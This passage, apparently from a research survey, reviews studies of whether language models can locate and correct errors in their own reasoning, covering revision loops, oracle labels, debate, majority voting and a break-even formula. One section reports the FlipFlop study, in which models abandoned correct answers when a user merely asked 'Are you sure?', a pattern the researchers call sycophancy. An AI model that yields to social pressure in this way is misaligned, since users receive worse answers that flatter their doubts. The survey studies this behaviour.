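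### Newer models are better at finding errors

Scores on both tests have since risen. *Towards Reasoning Ability of Small Language Models* (2025) reports an MR-Score of 55.6 for Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, above GPT-4-Turbo's. The larger change came with reasoning models. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) repeated the BIG-Bench Mistake test in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*. The table shows how often, in percent, five of the models correctly located the mistake.

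| Model | Brackets | Logical deduction | Arithmetic | Tracking objects | Word sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 17.1 | 40.7 | 44.0 | 62.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 15.2 | 57.2 | 76.0 | 82.9 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 38.1 | 76.8 | 76.4 | 83.8 | 50.8 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.5 | 78.3 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 50.7 |
| o3 | 88.7 | 82.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 64.3 |

The two Qwen3 models are the same size, but only the Thinking version is a reasoning model. It did much better on brackets, logical deduction and word sorting, and hardly better on the other two tasks.

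High scores on older tests can overstate how well models find errors, because the errors in those tests come from older models. ProcessBench, as *NCV* (2025) describes it, contains 3,400 mathematics solutions in which human experts marked the first error. In *OPV*, Wu, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested open models on it, taking the majority of eight judgements. Without seeing the correct answer, gpt-oss-120b was right about whether a solution contained an error 96% of the time, and about the exact location 85% of the time. Those figures fell to 76% and 58% on OPV-Bench, a new set with solutions from stronger models. The judges mostly erred by accepting flawed solutions. Wu and colleagues argue that reasoning models make subtler mistakes. OPV-Bench also covers a wider range of problems, which may explain part of the fall.

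Including the correct answer in the prompt can help considerably, but a model checking its own work on a new problem doesn't have that answer. On OPV-Bench, including it raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy at naming the exact step where the reasoning went wrong from 57% to 67%. Recent studies that use a strong model to mark errors often give it the answer. For example, the grading prompt written for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* includes a full reference solution.

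A model can find some errors it would otherwise miss if the prompt directs it to look in the right way. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) searched for prompts that would get gpt-oss-120b to identify the errors in 140 faulty proofs. The search produced 12 prompts, each encouraging a different way of grading, and the paper concludes that with such guidance even small open models can find errors reliably. But the prompts were chosen for how well they worked on those same proofs, and running more checks also gives a model more chances to reject a sound proof.

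### Cutting the reasoning into separate thoughts

In most of these tests, the judge read another model's work. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) instead studied frozen models locating errors in their own reasoning, and found that the models did this better when they had written the reasoning in separate steps.

Their method, Thought-ICS (Iterative Correction Sampling of Thoughts), prompts the model to write one thought (an observation, calculation or deduction) followed by a closing marker. The model ends each thought itself by writing the marker. Software then stops generation, adds the thought to the prompt and requests the next one. If a check finds the final answer wrong, the model receives its thoughts as a numbered list and names the first faulty one. The software deletes that thought and everything after it, and the model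 continues from there.

In one example, a model had to work out how fast particles must travel for two-thirds of them to reach a detector before decaying. It chose a wrong answer and marked step 10 as the error. Restarting from step 9 gave the same wrong answer. The model then marked step 6, where it had set up an inequality the wrong way round. It restarted from step 5, applied the law of exponential decay, and got the right answer.

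Samanta and colleagues tested eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion weights on mathematics, science and common-sense questions. They first used oracle labels to limit correction to answers that were actually wrong. They compared the error locations the models gave with those identified by Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, using the earliest when these three disagreed. This reference is only approximate, because the three identified the same step 51% of the time and were within one step of each other 74% of the time.

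The important measure is how often the steps the software keeps are free of errors. This was 60% to 80% of the time with separate thoughts and 30% to 45% with an ordinary chain of thought. A model could also succeed by always blaming step 1, but the larger models' choices clustered around the reference location. The comparison somewhat exaggerates how much separate thoughts help models find errors, because with an ordinary chain the model had to quote the faulty passage exactly for the software to find it. The model and the reference both supplied a usable quotation in only a third of those cases.

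Locating errors more accurately led to more repairs. A new attempt was two to four times as likely to succeed when the steps kept from the original reasoning were free of errors, although the difference averaged only about 5 percentage points per attempt.

With oracle labels, Thought-ICS typically raised accuracy by 20 to 40 points over an ordinary chain of thought, but not all of this came from finding errors. Writing in separate thoughts raised accuracy by 6.5 points on average before any correction, and by much more for some models. On AIME, a demanding mathematics competition, gpt-oss-20b rose from 21% to 61% with separate thoughts alone, then to 72% with corrections. On multiple-choice questions, an oracle label also lets a model keep trying until it hits the right option. Samanta and colleagues acknowledge that some of the method's success may come from resampling instead of self-correction.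 They didn't run the control that Tyen and colleagues used, which restarts from a random step.

### Repeated checks can break right answers

Without oracle labels, the model must decide for itself whether its answer needs correcting. Samanta and colleagues tried a single check and three rules for combining nine checks. The rules sent an answer for correction if any, most or all of the nine checks rejected it. "Broken" is the share of initially right answers that ended up wrong, and "fixed" is the share of initially wrong answers that ended up right.

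| Rule for rejecting an answer | False acceptance | False rejection | Broken | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single check | 31.7% | 33.1% | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Any of nine | 5.4% | 69.1% | 21.4% | 8.1% |
| Majority of nine | 29.8% | 30.1% | 12.7% | 6.3% |
| All nine | 65.3% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 3.5% |

A stricter rule catches more errors but also sends more right answers for correction. Under every rule, the percentage of right answers that correction made wrong was larger than the percentage of wrong answers it fixed. The effect on overall accuracy therefore depends on how many answers were right at first. With a single check, correction would raise overall accuracy only if fewer than about 36% of the answers were right at first.

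The checks also got worse over successive rounds. Models flagged more of the wrong answers, but the share of right answers they accepted fell sharply. Selection probably explains much of this, because a right answer leaves the loop once the model accepts it. The only right answers left in later rounds are ones the model has already misjudged, and each further round can replace them with wrong ones.

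The risk of losing an initially right answer varied with how the run ended. When the model eventually accepted an answer, it had changed only 2.5% of the initially right answers to wrong ones and corrected 6.4% of the initially wrong ones. When it rejected its answer but could not find a faulty step, 51.3% of the initially right answers ended up wrong, and when it reached the maximum number of rounds, 77.4% did. Samanta and colleagues therefore added a safeguard that returns the model's first answer whenever a run ends in either of the last two ways.

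Across their eight models and six question sets, correction without the safeguard lowered accuracy by about 0.7 points on average compared with the first answer written in separate thoughts, while correction with the safeguard raised it by about 1.3 points. On AIME, gpt-oss-20b's first answers were 61% accurate, compared with 30% after correction without the safeguard and 63% after correction with it. On every model except the smallest, the full method beat two methods that rewrite the whole answer. But those methods started from ordinary chains of thought, and most of the full method's advantage came from writing in separate thoughts.

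### Errors in the model's own turn

A model may leave an error in place even when it can recognise it. In *Self-Correction Bench*, the test with planted errors described earlier, Tsui measures this as a "blind spot":

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the error in the user's message)

If a model reaches the right answer 80% of the time when the error is in the user's turn but 20% of the time when it is in the model's own turn, its blind spot is 75%. The earlier figure of 64.5% is the average blind spot across simple slips, errors planted in school word problems, and errors from models' solutions to harder mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

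Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With thinking mode off, Qwen3-32B reached the right answer in 4.5% of cases without the word and 79.3% with it. With thinking mode on, it did so in 89.4% of cases. So these models could often correct the error but did not start doing so on their own.

Tsui traces this to training data. In several widely used sets of example answers, the typical answer contains no words such as "Wait" or "However" that might introduce a correction. In two sets written by reasoning models, which have little or no blind spot, the typical answer contains 30 of them in one set and 170 in the other.

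Whether the text is labelled as the model's or the user's has a separate effect. In two small models, Tsui measured how activations differed between errors in the model's own turn and errors in the user's message. Shifting the activations towards the pattern for user errors made the models correct more errors in their own turn, without any change to the text. The word "Wait" produced almost no shift in that direction, so it seems to work through a different mechanism.

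Every test case contained an error, so the results don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

von Recum and colleagues found similar resilience in nine open reasoning models. They took chains that had led to right answers, inserted a wrong step or a false fact, and let the same model continue. The models usually still reached the right answer, though smaller models did so less reliably and early disruptions did more damage. Expressions of doubt such as "wait" helped. Rewording a chain without changing its meaning removed many of these expressions and lowered accuracy. Recovery could also be expensive, with some disruptions more than tripling the length of the chain. As in Tsui's main test, the errors were planted, and here the model had already shown that it could solve the problem.

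### Are stronger models' remaining errors harder to fix?

In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) reports an "accuracy-correction paradox", in which weaker models fix a larger share of their own errors than stronger ones. Three models attempted 500 of the more complex GSM8K problems. Li then asked each model whether its wrong solutions were correct, and separately asked it to check and correct them. In another test, the prompt also included a hint about where the error was.

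| Model | Accuracy | Wrong answers | Detected | Corrected without hint | Corrected with hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Chat | 94.0% | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70.4% | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 66.4% | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |

Claude 3 Haiku recognised only 10% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected 29%, probably because being asked to check each step led it to solve the problem again.

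The paradox is based on very few answers. DeepSeek corrected 5 of its 30 errors, and correcting 8 would have matched GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate. The 95% confidence interval for DeepSeek's correction rate is 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models.

Li's explanation is that stronger models make fewer but "deeper" errors, such as misunderstanding the problem, while weaker models make more calculation errors. Li reports that calculation errors made up 62% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. But the models classified their own errors, and nobody checked the labels. The DeepSeek percentages can't describe all 30 errors, since no whole number out of 30 rounds to 22%, though they would fit a sample of nine. Claude 3 Haiku also fits the explanation poorly, since it had the highest correction rate even though only 37% of its errors were calculation errors.

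Li concludes that hints about the error's location hurt every model, but DeepSeek corrected more errors with them. The hints were the models' own guesses, so the lower correction rates for the other two models don't contradict the finding by Tyen and colleagues that true locations help.

In the larger experiment by Samanta and colleagues, by contrast, a weaker model repaired a smaller share of its errors than two stronger ones. On three sets of competition mathematics problems, Llama 3B initially answered 9% correctly and repaired 15% of its errors. The two gpt-oss models started at about 62% and repaired 34% and 38%. The models had several attempts and were told, based on oracle labels, when their answers were wrong, so the test differs from Li's. Still, its results don't fit a general rule that stronger models repair a smaller share of their errors.

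There is better evidence that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, including the cross-test by Kadavath and colleagues and the lower scores on OPV-Bench. A direct test of Li's explanation would give every model the same set of wrong solutions to repair, taken from both weak and strong models.

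## Does asking a model to review and revise its answer improve it?

Revision raises accuracy when a model corrects more answers than it spoils. When models from 2023 revised their answers to reasoning problems without outside help, accuracy usually fell. Some newer models gain from revising, most clearly on problems where they can check an answer one condition at a time, but revision still lowers accuracy in many settings.

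### A loop of answers and feedback

Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, made the idea popular. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one frozen model for the whole loop. The model answers, writes feedback on its answer, and then writes a new answer with all the earlier versions and feedback in its context. The loop runs for up to four rounds. In one example, the model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to *N* one at a time. It then writes feedback that this is slow and suggests the formula *N*(*N* + 1)/2, which it uses in the next version.

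Across seven tasks and three OpenAI models, scores rose by about 20 points on average. Some of the largest gains were in evaluators' preferences rather than in accuracy. For dialogue, GPT-4's score rose from 25.4 to 74.6. These figures are shares of direct comparisons, so evaluators preferred the revised reply about three times out of four. Specific feedback mattered much more on some tasks than on others. When ChatGPT rewrote a text to reverse its sentiment, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. When it sped up programs, the corresponding scores were 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8.

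Mathematics was the exception. On GSM8K, revision raised ChatGPT's score only from 74.8% to 75.0% and GPT-4's from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues found that ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the solutions. About 25% of the solutions were wrong, so ChatGPT must have approved at least three quarters of the wrong ones. When an outside source told the model whether its answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points.

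*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes a method for retrying the same task. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong, and the software puts up to three of the latest notes into the prompt for the next attempt. In a simulated household, a model had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It picked up the mug first and then failed to use the lamp. It wrote that it should have looked for the lamp first and that the lamp was on desk 1, and its second attempt succeeded.

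Reflexion rarely relied on the model's judgement alone to decide that an attempt had failed. For household tasks, a simple rule triggered a new attempt if the model kept repeating an action or took more than 30 steps, and the model completed 130 of 134 tasks. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, the software compared each answer with the correct one, known as an oracle label. With this feedback, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 68% to 80% in a setup that also gave it the relevant passages. For programming, the model wrote its own tests and the software ran them. GPT-4's success rate on HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, rose from 80.1% to 91.0%.

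The programming results also depend heavily on the tests. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, the same method lowered GPT-4's success rate from 80.1% to 77.1%. Of the programs that passed all the model's own tests, 16.3% were wrong on MBPP, compared with 1.4% on HumanEval. Shinn and colleagues also tried removing the tests on 50 hard Rust problems. GPT-4 then solved 52%, compared with 60% with no revision and 68% with the full method. The drop from 60% to 52% is only four programs, but a plausible explanation is that without tests the model couldn't tell when to stop, so it kept editing programs that already worked.

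### Revision with and without the answer key

Huang and colleagues measured how much of the reported improvement depended on oracle labels, which indicate whether an answer is correct. They allowed up to two rounds of revision. With the labels, revision stopped at the first correct answer, so the model could not replace it with a wrong one. Without them, the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table shows accuracy in percent.

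| Model and questions | First answer | With oracle label | One round without | Two rounds without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

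Revised answers scored higher than first answers in every test with the oracle and in none without it. Some of the differences amount to a small number of answers. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 of the GSM8K problems, so its drop from 95.5% to 89.0% means 13 fewer correct answers.

Much of the oracle gain can come from guessing. CommonSenseQA has five options per question. If a model answered wrongly and then picked at random from the options it had not yet tried, two more attempts would find the right answer half the time. Such guessing would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached.

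Asking for a review seems to have caused some of the losses. One GSM8K problem asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75, but when then prompted to "find problems with your answer", it replied that it had made a mistake. On CommonSenseQA, the wrong options often look somewhat relevant, so a model searching for problems can easily switch to one of them.

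Rewording the review prompt did not eliminate the losses. Huang and colleagues tried three prompts on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2, including one which stated that the answer could be either correct or incorrect. Accuracy fell after revision in every case. On GSM8K, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to between 30.5% and 41.5% after two rounds. The smallest loss was GPT-4-Turbo's on the same problems, from 91.5% to 91.0%, or one answer out of 200.

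GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K problems. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right one with a wrong one than the reverse. Huang and colleagues conclude that the basic difficulty is judging whether the reasoning is correct.

An experiment that starts only from wrong answers also gives revision an oracle's advantage. Li let models check and re-solve a problem for up to three rounds. GPT-3.5 corrected 67.9% of its wrong answers, compared with 26.8% in a single pass. But the score takes the best result across the rounds, and the test included no right answers that the model could have changed to wrong ones.

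### Debate, majority votes and weak first prompts

Revision also uses more computation than a single answer, so it should be compared with a method that uses the same amount. Huang and colleagues made this comparison for debate, in which several copies of a model read each other's answers and then answer again. They ran three copies of ChatGPT on the full GSM8K test and compared the results with majority votes over the same number of answers. A single answer was right 76.7% of the time.

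| Answers generated | Majority vote | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | – |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% |

Debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a majority vote. A second round of debate added three answers without improving accuracy, while adding three answers to the vote raised its accuracy by 2.9 points. Huang and colleagues therefore regard debate as another way to find the answer that several attempts agree on, with the model doing the counting.

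Revision can also improve an answer by making up for an unclear first prompt. One of the Self-Refine tasks was to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, scored by the share of concepts included. Revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44.0 to 67.0. However, the first prompt didn't make clear that the text had to include every concept, and only the feedback prompt made the model look for missing ones. When Huang and colleagues added this requirement to the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and revising them with the Self-Refine prompts lowered the score to 75.1.

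### Four puzzles that a program can check

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 in four domains where a program can check any answer, with 100 problems in each:

- Game of 24 asks for an arithmetic expression that combines four given numbers to make 24.
- Graph colouring asks for a colour for each point in a network, so that no two connected points match.
- Blocksworld asks for a plan that stacks blocks in a given arrangement.
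- Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with obscure names for the actions, such as "succumb".

In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in a separate prompt. If it accepted the solution, the loop ended. Otherwise, its criticism and all the earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. Other versions replaced GPT-4 as the judge with a sound verifier, a program that never misjudges a solution. The verifier either reported only that the answer was wrong or also named the first error. In the final version, called resampling here, GPT-4 received only the original prompt each time, until the verifier accepted an answer. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

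| Domain | One answer | Self-critique | Verifier, "wrong" only | Verifier, first error | Verifier, resampling | Majority vote of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 36 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 38 | 37 | 40 | 14 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 60 | 87 | 68 | 42 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 10 | 8 | 9 | 4 |

Self-critique lowered the score in three domains, while the sound verifier raised it in all four. Resampling with up to 15 attempts achieved most of that gain, and with 25 attempts it beat every form of feedback except in Blocksworld. Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement comes from having many guesses and a reliable way to recognise a correct one. Blocksworld fits this conclusion less well, because feedback that named the first error brought the score there to 87%, compared with 68% from resampling.

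GPT-4's verdicts in graph colouring show how a respectable accuracy figure can hide a useless judge. It judged 500 proposed colourings and was right about 362 of them, or 72.4%. The error rates in the paper give these counts:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid colourings | 5 | 113 | 118 |
| Invalid colourings | 25 | 357 | 382 |
| Total | 30 | 470 | 500 |

Of the 500 colourings, 23.6% were valid, so rejecting every one would have been right 76.4% of the time. GPT-4 accepted 30 of them, and only 5 of those (17%) were valid.

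A verdict of "correct" is evidence for an answer only if the judge accepts a larger share of right answers than of wrong ones, that is, if 1 − *r* is greater than *a*. Here GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of valid colourings and 6.5% of invalid ones. It accepted so few that the difference may be due to chance: it accepted 5 valid colourings, and random picking would have included about 7. Its verdicts were probably uninformative rather than consistently backwards.

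This also explains the fall from 16% to 2%. GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, so it usually discarded its correct answers and ran through all 15 rounds. Its criticisms were also unreliable, because they often mentioned connections that were not in the network.

In Game of 24, GPT-4 was a much better judge, accepting 10.4% of wrong answers and rejecting 20.7% of right ones, but the solver was weak. If 5 of 100 first answers are right, a judge with those error rates accepts about 4 right answers and 10 wrong ones. Each further round gives it another chance to accept a wrong answer.

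On Blocksworld, GPT-4 was fairly good at both solving problems and judging plans. It solved 40% of the problems at the first attempt, accepted 18.6% of wrong plans and rejected 15.5% of right ones. At those rates, about three quarters of the plans it accepted in the first round would be right. Self-critique solved 55% of the problems, compared with 42% for majority voting. Voting is a weak baseline here because a problem can have many valid plans, so right answers may not match each other. *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* also reports 55% with self-critique, compared with 88% with a sound verifier, and cautions that the small gain over a single answer may not come from the model's verdicts alone.

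### The net change from one round

The effect of a round of revision depends on how often the first answers are right, how well the model judges them, and what happens to the answers it rejects. Let *f* be the chance that a rejected wrong answer becomes right, and *b* the chance that a rejected right answer becomes wrong. As before, *p* is the share of first answers that are right, *a* is the false acceptance rate, and *r* is the false rejection rate. Suppose the model doesn't change the answers it accepts.

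Wrong answers make up 1 − *p* of the total. The model rejects a share 1 − *a* of them and repairs a share *f* of those. Right answers make up *p* of the total. The model rejects a share *r* of them and spoils a share *b* of those. So:

change in accuracy = (1 − *p*)(1 − *a*)*f* − *p*·*r*·*b*

Suppose a model misses half of its errors (*a* = 0.5) and rejects a tenth of its right answers (*r* = 0.1). When it revises the answers it rejected, it corrects 40% of the wrong ones (*f* = 0.4) and spoils half of the right ones (*b* = 0.5). If half of 1,000 first answers are right, the model rejects 250 wrong answers and corrects 100 of them. It also rejects 50 right answers and spoils 25 of them. Accuracy rises by 7.5 percentage points.

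If 900 of the 1,000 answers are right, the same model rejects 50 wrong answers and repairs 20 of them, but it also rejects 90 right answers and spoils 45. Its judgement hasn't changed, but accuracy falls by 2.5 points because there are fewer wrong answers to repair and more right answers to spoil.

Setting the change to zero gives the accuracy at which revision stops paying:

break-even *p* = (1 − *a*)*f* / [(1 − *a*)*f* + *r*·*b*]

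For this model it is 80%. An oracle label makes *r* zero, which removes the loss and leaves only the gain.

The calculation treats *f* and *b* as fixed, but when a model makes few errors, those errors may be harder for it to repair. Models also sometimes rewrite answers they did not reject. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) avoids this second problem by measuring only outcomes. The recovery rate is the share of wrong answers that end up right, and the harm rate is the share of right answers that end up wrong. These rates replace (1 − *a*)*f* and *r*·*b* in the formula. The break-even points below are calculated from three of Zhang's results. BoolQ consists of yes-or-no questions about a passage.

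| Model and task | First accuracy | Recovery rate | Harm rate | Change in points | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | 87% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 20.7% | 1.4% | +1.7 | 94% |

The two Llama models corrected the same share of their wrong answers, and the larger one changed a much smaller share of its right answers to wrong ones. Its accuracy still fell because it had many more right answers to begin with.

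The large gain for Llama-3.1-8B may be partly due to a weak first attempt. Its initial score of 17.4% on GSM8K is surprisingly low for a newer model, since GPT-3.5 had solved 75.9% of the same problems in 2023. Some of Zhang's set-ups ask only for a final answer, which would leave the model little room to work out a solution.

### Asking "Are you sure?"

Challenging a model's answer can make the model change it, even when the challenge contains no new information. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) ran the FlipFlop experiment on ten models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Each model answered a classification question, and a simulated user then challenged the answer whether or not it was right. Over 67,640 conversations, the models changed 46% of their answers and lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on average.

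All ten models changed a larger share of their wrong answers than of their right ones, so the changes were some indication of which answers were wrong. The models still lost accuracy, for the reason the formula gives. GPT-4's first answers were right about 88% of the time. It changed 10.4% of the right ones, which lowered its accuracy by about 9 points. It also changed 30.3% of the wrong ones, which would have regained only about 3.5 points even if every new answer had been right. The reported net loss was 6.4 points.

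The wording of the challenge made a large difference. Scores fell by an average of 7.2 points after "Are you absolutely certain about that?" and 22.9 points after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Laban and colleagues interpret the result as sycophancy, a tendency to agree with what the user seems to believe. Such a drop reflects how a model responds to social pressure as much as its ability to judge an answer.

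### Do neutral prompts fix the problem?

In *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Self-Correction Ability*, Liu, Nassereldine and colleagues (2024) argue that the drops in accuracy that Huang and colleagues reported came from the prompt and the temperature. The prompt told the model to find problems with its answer, which hints that the answer is wrong. Huang and colleagues had also set the temperature to 1 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

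At a temperature of 1, a model that gives "correct" a probability of 0.9 will still reject the answer one time in ten, whereas at 0 it never will. If most first answers are right, random reversals will ruin more answers than they correct. In Liu and colleagues' tests, higher temperatures made revision worse for GPT-3.5 but hardly affected GPT-4-Turbo. Temperature can't explain all the losses, though, because accuracy still fell when Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4-Turbo and Llama 2 at 0.

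Liu and colleagues compared three sets of prompts with different wording, all at a temperature of 0. The first told the model to find problems, the second asked whether the answer was correct or incorrect, and the third asked the model to verify whether the response was "the most appropriate answer". The table shows average accuracy, in percent, across six question sets.

| Model | First answer | "Find problems" | "Correct or incorrect" | Neutral |
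|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 74.8 | 69.1 | 73.5 | 75.9 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 89.1 | 80.5 | 86.7 | 89.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.8 | 62.1 | 71.8 | 74.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 55.2 | 56.0 | 55.8 | 56.1 |

With the neutral wording, revision raised scores instead of lowering them, but by about a point or less, and each revised answer took three calls to the model. In Huang and colleagues' GSM8K test, a majority vote over three answers raised the score by 5.8 points.

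Liu and colleagues explain the gain by comparing revision to a chain of thought, since both give the model more written reasoning to build on. Their results on CommonSenseQA support the comparison. GPT-3.5 scored 75.35% when it answered without reasoning. After a revision in which it gave its reasons before its verdict, it scored 75.92%, the same as with a chain of thought and no revision. When it gave the verdict first, accuracy fell to 74.77%.

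The reported gains were much larger for some models in the Qwen2.5 family. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 74.5% to 88.6% for the model with 14 billion weights, but only from 85.2% to 85.5% for the one with 3 billion. Oddly, the larger model's first answers were much less accurate. The cause may have been something other than weak reasoning, such as answers in the wrong format, and revision may have fixed it.

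Later evidence supports the claim about prompt wording more than the claim about a general ability to self-correct. Zhang tested five revision prompts on 11 models, using the same first BoolQ answers for each prompt. Average accuracy fell with all five, though least with the neutral prompt. Stronger encouragement to change answers added more errors than corrections.

### Conditions for a fair test

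Kamoi and colleagues argue in their survey that much of the disagreement comes from mixing up three questions: whether a model can improve its best first answer using only its own abilities, whether it can do so with outside information, and whether the final result is better than what other methods achieve.

An experiment on the first question must not use oracle labels, and its first prompt must be written as carefully as its revision prompts. Kamoi and colleagues call a test with oracle labels "unrealistic", because the labels would not be available in real use, and a test with a weak first prompt "unfair". By these standards, Reflexion's HotpotQA test is unrealistic because it uses the correct answers, and parts of Self-Refine are unfair. In some Self-Refine tasks, the worked examples in the first prompt had the wrong target labels, while the revision prompts had appropriate instructions.

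After excluding such studies, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work in which models successfully revised their answers on general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback. They attribute this to poor feedback, since models can usually improve an answer when the feedback is reliable. Code interpreters and search engines can provide reliable feedback. Fine-tuning can also help, but many of the fine-tuning methods they reviewed needed more than 100,000 training examples.

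They allow for exceptions where checking is clearly easier than answering. If a model has to name politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. They also expect revision to work well in Game of 24, where checking an answer takes only a little arithmetic. Stechly and colleagues' results show that an easy check helps only if the model carries it out reliably and acts on the result. When they gave GPT-4 expressions that did equal 24, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some that it had just evaluated correctly.

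### Newer models gain most where answers are easy to check

More recent models seem to carry out such checks much better. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models at a temperature of 0 without oracle labels. One task was Boolean satisfiability (SAT), which asks for true-or-false values that make every clause of a logical formula true. These values can be hard to find, but checking them only requires going through the clauses. Another task was BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a varied collection of difficult reasoning tasks. The results below are for its open-ended questions. "Spoiled" is the percentage of right first answers that became wrong, and "repaired" is the percentage of wrong ones that became right, both calculated from the paper's counts.

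| Model | SAT accuracy | Spoiled | Repaired | BBEH accuracy | Spoiled | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 35 → 65 | 6 | 50 | 17 → 26 | 24 | 15 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76 → 94 | 0 | 74 | 29 → 32 | 24 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 79 → 93 | <1 | 68 | 35 → 47 | 7 | 22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 61 → 83 | <1 | 58 | 38 → 43 | 25 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97 → 100 | 0 | 100 | 81 → 82 | <1 | 9 |

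On SAT problems, the models corrected at least half of their errors and changed few or no correct answers to wrong ones. By contrast, GPT-4 rejected nearly all valid graph colourings, although the puzzles and prompts differed.

All five models also gained on BBEH, but three of them gained only because their initial accuracy was low. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed a larger share of its right answers to wrong ones than of its wrong answers to right ones. At those rates, revision would lower its accuracy if more than about 37% of its first answers were right. Gemini 3 Pro started at 81% accuracy and still gained slightly, because it almost never changed a right answer to a wrong one.

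Stav and colleagues then asked two strong models to rate how easy each BBEH task is to verify. Tasks rated easier to verify tended to show larger gains (a rank correlation of 0.65). Tasks that are not easy to check and need little reasoning, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss.

Revision can also make answers worse when there is no clear standard of correctness. In the word game Codenames, a player gives a one-word clue to help a partner guess certain words. When asked to reconsider, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models improved, so the drop seems specific to Haiku rather than to the task.

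On Kamoi and colleagues' first question, Stav and colleagues' results are more favourable than those of the earlier studies. The third question remains open because Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with a majority vote or with a longer first attempt.

Results were less encouraging in Zhang's broader survey of 29 open models, where revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task. Losses were most common on BoolQ, where 20 of 28 models did worse, compared with 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. The combinations did not all use the same procedure, so these counts can't be used to rank the models. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that when small models correct themselves, reasoning beyond a certain length is associated with lower accuracy.

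If revision helps some answers and harms others, one could revise only the answers likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers to select those answers using features of the first answer, such as its confidence, without changing the language model. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, revising everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but revising selectively left it at 56.1%. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the surviving records don't establish that every classifier was tested on data separate from its training data.

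## Is a model better at choosing among its own answers than at producing one?

A model can sample several answers and choose one instead of rewriting a single answer. The result depends on how well it can tell its right answers from its wrong ones. When researchers in 2024 asked models to pick the best of four of their own answers, most of the picks were hardly better than random. Methods that use more samples and more checking do better, and some beat a majority vote.

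### How much there is to gain

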